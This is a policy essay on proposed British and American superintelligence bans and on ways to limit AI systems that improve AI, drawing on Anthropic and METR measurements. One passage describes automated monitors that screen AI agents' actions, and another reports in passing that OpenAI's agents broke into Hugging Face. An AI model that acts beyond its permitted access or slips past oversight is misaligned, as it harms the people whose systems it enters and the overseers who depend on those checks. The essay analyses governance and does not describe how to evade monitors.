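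The words "could lead to" superintelligence seem vulnerable for similar reasons. A judge would have to imagine how a present system might contribute to a future one, and the phrase doesn't specify how likely that must be, so even a one-in-a-million chance could count.

The listed traits would be easier to defend. The court in *Johnson* accepted that a law may use a phrase like "substantial risk" when a jury applies it to what somebody actually did. American antitrust law has also survived for more than a century, even though it requires companies to judge what counts as an unreasonable restraint of trade. A jury deciding whether a particular system greatly speeds up AI research would at least have a real system to consider.

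Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires criminal offences to be reasonably foreseeable. If Parliament attached prison sentences to the British definition, defendants would have a good argument that they could not have predicted which authorities were "relevant" or how much damage was "serious". A British court can't strike down an Act of Parliament, but it could interpret the Act narrowly or declare it incompatible with the convention.

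The timing problem also affects developers who intend to obey either bill. They may not learn that they have built a forbidden system until they test it after training.

The American bill reduces this problem by punishing only people who are at least reckless. In American law, this usually means that they knew about a substantial risk and ignored it without a good reason. A company that trained a small model and was surprised by what it could do would have a defence, but a company that had forecast that its next model would probably automate most of its research would not. Reason objects to the criminal penalties for reckless violations, but a law limited to intentional violations would be very weak, because hardly anybody intends to lose control of an AI system.

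A drawback of the recklessness standard is that written warnings become evidence against the people who wrote them. OpenAI admitted that it knew of a risk when it announced in August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Under the American bill, a prosecutor could read such a statement to the jury. Lawyers would therefore advise companies to write less down and perhaps to run fewer tests. Courts can punish people who deliberately avoid learning the truth, but prosecutors would find it hard to prove that a company had skipped a test for that reason.

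One remedy is to let a developer ask the department for a ruling before training starts, and to protect the developer from prosecution if it follows the ruling. Congress could also begin with testing. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an earlier Senate bill archived by AGORA, would require the Secretary of Energy to set up a programme for evaluating advanced AI. A few years of results might show which traits inspectors can measure well enough to justify a prison sentence.

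### The British bill in Parliament

Sobel's bill had little chance of becoming law. It is a private member's bill, meaning that an individual MP introduced it rather than the government. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that such bills very rarely pass because they lack parliamentary time and government support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that the government had not backed the bill. The government had also rejected a much smaller measure, a "kill switch" power to turn off an AI model in an emergency, so it was unlikely to accept a ban.

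The Commons scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's general principles, for Friday 13 November 2026. It is unclear whether MPs reached it that day. On Fridays set aside for these bills, MPs usually have time to debate only the first few listed, and a single MP can block any of the others by shouting "object".

A bill like this can still put pressure on a government. Labour had promised in its manifesto to regulate "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, and LabourList's article criticised ministers for introducing no bill more than a year later. Darren Jones, another Labour MP, wrote an open letter to the prime minister and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, urging the United Nations to step in. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for a new AI law. But supporting a general AI law doesn't mean supporting Sobel's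 definition, and a government bill might regulate the companies without banning superintelligence.

The British bill would have limited reach on its own. It forbids operating a superintelligence as well as developing one, so it could stop a British company from running a banned model in Britain, but not an American company from training that model in Texas. The drafters recognised this and wanted Britain to build an international coalition for a wider ban.

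### The American bill before and after the midterms

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and that people should not be "playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought the present course would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

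Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, opposed the American bill on the day it was announced. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports a federal AI agency and can accept a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, but he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. The bill would partly address this objection by making it American policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad. But the ban at home would not wait for those agreements, so it is fair of Marcus to call it unilateral.

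The day before the bill was introduced, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. His Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory pre-release licences for new models, while the bill would require federal approval.

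Casar said Trump wanted to encourage superintelligence. The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so Trump may be thinking of data centres and chatbots rather than a machine that could overthrow the government. The double meaning makes the debate harder to follow. Some of Trump's supporters could oppose a ban on superintelligence because they think it would outlaw AI, and the precursor rule gives them some reason to think so.

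In November the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona who helped introduce the bill, wanted the pause and the ban at the top of her party's agenda "on day 1".

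The existing bill will not get that far, because it was still with committees in both houses after the election and unfinished bills expire when a new Congress begins in January 2027. The sponsors would have to introduce it again. Even if every Democrat supported it, it would be four votes short of the 60 normally needed to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a veto from Trump would require two-thirds of each house, which is 31 more votes than the Democrats have in the House and 11 more than they have in the Senate.

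Many Democrats would probably not support it anyway, and the party had not settled who should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special AI panel, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own powers.

Casar's priorities also narrowed. In early November he posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In an interview released on 11 November he proposed a "skinny bill" on this alone, which he thought some Republicans might support. That bill would need its own definition, because the September bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

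## Limits on AI systems that improve AI

Like Casar, three groups singled out recursive self-improvement. On 24 September 2026, the day after he and Sanders introduced their bill, the groups proposed an international limit on it. Two of them, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, had helped to organise the Global Call. The third, AI Safety Connect, was holding a conference alongside the UN General Assembly. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to "limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until it can be done safely". By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed it.

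The signatories ask for a limit on RSI, which is weaker than a prohibition, and they do not define RSI or specify how much of it to allow. They complain that "the companies set, measure, and judge their own limits", and want governments to turn those limits into "a common, independently verified threshold". This is a better starting point than the Global Call had, because at least one company has already written down a threshold.

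They single out this process because AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and AI that improves itself would widen the gap. A limit would also give more time to deal with other dangers. El Cronista's *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections* reports that Katarina Slama, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, gave another reason at the conference. She said that as AI takes over more of the process, it becomes extremely difficult to ensure that a new system has the goals its makers wanted.

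The signatories also want an independent authority whose safety requirements cover "internal deployment". This matters because an AI system that does AI research runs inside the company, often long before the public can use it.

The Future of Life Institute also signed. Its policy director, Brakel (2026), asks countries in *We must pressure AI companies* to press companies to limit RSI immediately and to invest in hardware that could verify a later deal between the United States and China. Until that hardware exists, countries would largely have to trust the companies to keep to the limit.

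### How the loop works

AI developers improve their models by repeating a cycle in which researchers choose a question, design an experiment, write and run the code, interpret the result, and use what they learn to train a better model. A feedback loop begins when the model takes over some of these steps, because each new model does them faster and the next one arrives sooner.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose a new model takes 12 months to develop, each model makes its developer s times as fast as the one before, and each successor takes d times as much work because the easy improvements are gone. The nth model then takes

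12 × (d ÷ s)^(n − 1) months.

If s is 1.5 and d is 1.2, the second model takes 9.6 months and the tenth about seven weeks. If d is 1.6, each model takes longer than the one before, even though AI is helping just as much. Nobody knows the values of s and d for real developers, and shortages of chips or electricity could stop the process at any point.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company says it has not built one. But by the arithmetic above, progress can accelerate with people still involved, as long as each model speeds up the work by more than the work grows. A limit that applied only to full autonomy could miss most of the acceleration.

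Supporters of a limit see the loop of AI systems improving AI as the early sign that a ban on superintelligence lacks. Nobody can test a superintelligence before it exists, but the loop would already be running by then, and the developer would have records of who wrote the code and chose the experiments. A limit isn't a complete answer, since Genewein and colleagues count recursive improvement as only one of four routes to superintelligence.

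The loop also has no obvious starting point. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, expects RSI to unfold through "compounding improvements" in models, their tools and the ways agents work together. Anthropic's history fits that description. In 2023 its engineers copied short pieces of code from a chatbot. By 2025 agents were editing whole files, and in 2026 they worked for hours and delegated tasks to other agents. It is hard to say which of these changes a law should have forbidden.

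A clear limit can be set even when change is gradual. A car going at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than one going at 50, but speed limits work because police can measure speed. A similar limit on AI research is difficult because there is no agreed way to measure that research.

### Three possible limits

A legislature could require human approval, cap the share of research that AI does, or cap how much AI speeds up progress. The table compares each limit with the closest published figure for Anthropic, which has released more of this data than its rivals. The cap of one half is only an example.

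| Possible limit | Closest figure for Anthropic in 2026 | Who produced it | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI research without human approval | No measured area of research ran fully autonomously | Anthropic | No |
| AI does at most half of the research | Claude wrote over 80% of merged code but "led" 26% of research | Anthropic | Depends on the figure |
| AI at most doubles the pace of progress | Pace 1.9 times the earlier rate, mostly because of AI | METR, from Anthropic's data | Too close to call |

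### Requiring human approval

The IDAIS red line on self-improvement depended partly on human approval, but approval can mean very little when agents do most of the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion of their decisions that month. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person.

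Anthropic would have needed about 16,000 full-time staff just to spend ten seconds approving each of a billion decisions. A workable law would have to require approval of something larger than a single decision, such as each training run above a certain size. Inspectors could compare the approval signatures with the data centre's logs, and two inspectors would nearly always agree.

As with the IDAIS line, requiring approval doesn't slow the loop. A manager can approve a training run she doesn't understand, because agents may have chosen the experiments, written the code and produced the summary she relies on. Legislators could require her to have independent researchers reproduce a sample of the results before she approves a run. That would slow the work, which supporters of a limit would probably welcome.

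### Capping the share of research done by AI

A cap on AI's share of the research would apply much earlier, but the share depends heavily on what the inspector counts.

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

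A rough calculation shows how uncertain the count is. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would therefore have merged 800 in 2026. If Claude wrote 80% of those, she would have written the other 160 by hand, more than before, although Anthropic describes engineers as mostly directing and reviewing. Anthropic explains that its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and that other software generates some of the rest, so Claude's true share is probably higher than 80%. But a company close to a legal cap would have good reason to leave such gaps in its tracking.

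Lines of code are also a poor measure of research. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. By hours worked, AI did nearly all of this research, but people did the most important part if the measure is who decided what was worth doing.

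In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index meant to capture that difference. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises; Anthropic says Claude "leads" such tasks. By this measure, Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above.

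Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced.

Raters would disagree most about the boundary between AL3 and AL4. Suppose a researcher gives Claude a two-paragraph prompt, checks on it after three hours and redirects it once. One rater might call this close direction and another might call it supervision. If a company rated 260 of 1,000 tasks at AL4, and a second rater moved 60 of those down and 120 others up, the AL4 share would rise from 26% to 32% even though the work was the same. A law would also have to specify whether a ten-minute task counts as much as a ten-day one.

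Outside inspectors can't yet repeat the calculation because they don't have the internal records it requires. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. This would solve the problem only at Anthropic, for as long as the company continued to grant access.

OpenAI defines its threshold by a job rather than a share. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that, by OpenAI's own measurements, the company had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, under human direction. Because this is a capability threshold, an inspector could in principle test it on her own tasks, but she would need to know how often the system must succeed and how much help it may have. According to Help Net Security, more than half of OpenAI's successful agent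 tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. Whether that system qualifies as an intern depends on how much supervision an intern normally gets.

Anthropic has tested models on the research judgement that people still supply. It selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared their suggestions with the human's choice. It preferred the suggestion of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. On 127 moments when the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence of improvement, but both figures come from moments selected because the human had done badly.

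### Capping the acceleration

A cap on acceleration comes closest to what the signatories fear, which is progress too fast for institutions to follow. It also ignores help that makes no difference to the overall pace. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own work, explains why such help is common. If AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor k, the whole job goes

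1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

times as fast. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast, the whole goes only about 1.8 times as fast, and it can never reach 2 however large k becomes. At Anthropic, people reviewing code have already become a bottleneck.

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which amounts to AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In spring 2026 the company considered itself far below this threshold. Its staff estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, but Anthropic thought that doubling overall progress would require roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects that conversion and guesses that a roughly fivefold speedup of the researchers' labour would be enough.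 An inspector with accurate productivity data would still have to choose between conversion rates that differ by a factor of about eight.

The productivity data is poor too. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the sample size and framing of the staff survey, and said the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also applies only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it doesn't settle the question for Mythos.

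### METR inside Anthropic

The best independent measure comes from METR's next visit, from 12 August to 29 October, when its researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and included unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their main result, that scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated that the true figure for well-specified tasks was between 1.3 and 3.

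Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace rose by 90% and AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, so the central estimate puts Anthropic just under a threshold of 2. Applying the same 80% to the ends of the interval gives 1.4 and 2.4. Because that range includes the threshold, neither a regulator who had to prove a breach nor a developer who had to prove compliance could do so.

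Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings differently. She wrote that, from the report and the policy, "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised that the company would report within weeks on where it stood against its policy. In his statement, printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he conceded that AI is speeding up the research but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

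Outsiders can't check who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defends the redactions by arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a serious reason, and it would apply equally to a government inspector's report. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Its staff also disagreed about some of the evidence.

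Outsiders can test the models on sale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) did so for METR two weeks later in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Public models also give an incomplete picture. An earlier Anthropic estimate that excluded the newest unreleased models was 1.7 times rather than 1.9.

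### Twice as fast as when?

A cap on acceleration also needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline could determine whether the cap has been exceeded. METR cautions that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up.

Progress had also accelerated earlier. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly coinciding with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI was doing little of the research then, since Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's merged code until 2025. A cap that ignored causes would still have come close to triggering. A cap limited to acceleration caused by AI avoids this mistake, but it requires an estimate of how much AI contributed, and that is the part of METR's work with the weakest evidence.

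Comparing each year with the year before would be a mistake, even though it would keep the baseline current. A developer whose pace rose 1.9-fold every year would never exceed a twofold limit, yet after three years it would be working almost seven times as fast as at the start.

Measuring a sustained change also takes time. METR compared a year of recent progress with the period before it, and the uncertainty interval was still wide. If a regulator waited for a narrower one, the developer might train several more models in the meantime. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about them several times and wasn't confident.

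A limit on training compute would not have caught this acceleration either. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. MIRI's draft treaty sets its limit so low that the issue would hardly arise, but if a government set a much higher limit, the pace could double without any training run exceeding it.

### Slowing down

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They did not yet ask anyone to slow development. Chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the letter. A post on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는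 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), puts the number of employees who signed at 1,386.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had signed the letter and went further in an essay on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. His reasons were that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He also called for regulation. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that President Trump called fears about AI's risks "a hoax", while Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own.

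METR was inside Anthropic when Amodei published the essay, and it found that the company was moving about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is awkward for Amodei but not quite hypocritical, because Anthropic had written in June that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and that one company pausing alone "accomplishes much less". But every company can give that reason for not pausing alone, and if they all do, none of them will slow down.

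Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, the group that drafted the British bill, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a slower path to superintelligence "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat", because the dangerous system would still be built. He instead wants a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home, deter others from building it, and use the West's control over chips for verification.

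Delaying superintelligence would reduce the risk if the extra time produced useful safety research, so Miotti's "nothing" is too strong. If superintelligence built in 2028 had a 50% chance of causing a disaster, and each extra year of safety research cut the remaining risk by a tenth, waiting until 2032 would lower the chance to about 33%. How much safety research a delay produces depends partly on how companies slow down. In one sample week in July, Anthropic gave about 6% of its AI research compute to safety. Moving half of the rest to safety would give safety research nearly nine times as much compute. If Anthropic only delayed its releases, safety research would gain much less.

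But a better version of Miotti's point is that agreeing to a slower pace doesn't set a condition for stopping. If the chance of disaster were still 33% in 2032, a developer that had kept to the agreed pace could go ahead.

Those who think a ban is unattainable answer that governments won't agree to one in time. Anthropic points out that a meaningful pause, let alone a permanent ban, would require several companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had too. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. States took decades to build the verification and trust behind earlier arms control, and Anthropic says "we don't have that long". The American government's position supports this pessimism. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council on 23 September that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", according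 to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. On this view, a slowdown is worth seeking because companies can start it while governments work on verification.

The argument about verification also counts against a slowdown. Supporters of the nuclear freeze argued that a complete stop is easier to check than a ceiling, and the same seems true of AI research. A single project would violate an agreement between two countries to stop all AI-led research on new models. If they instead agreed to halve their pace, each would have to measure the other's pace, and METR's interval was as wide as 1.5 to 2.8 even though the company had invited it in.

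Miotti's ban would have only part of this advantage, because he wants other AI development to continue for defence and competitiveness. Agents would keep writing code and running experiments in the same data centres, and inspectors would still have to work out which experiments were leading to superintelligence.
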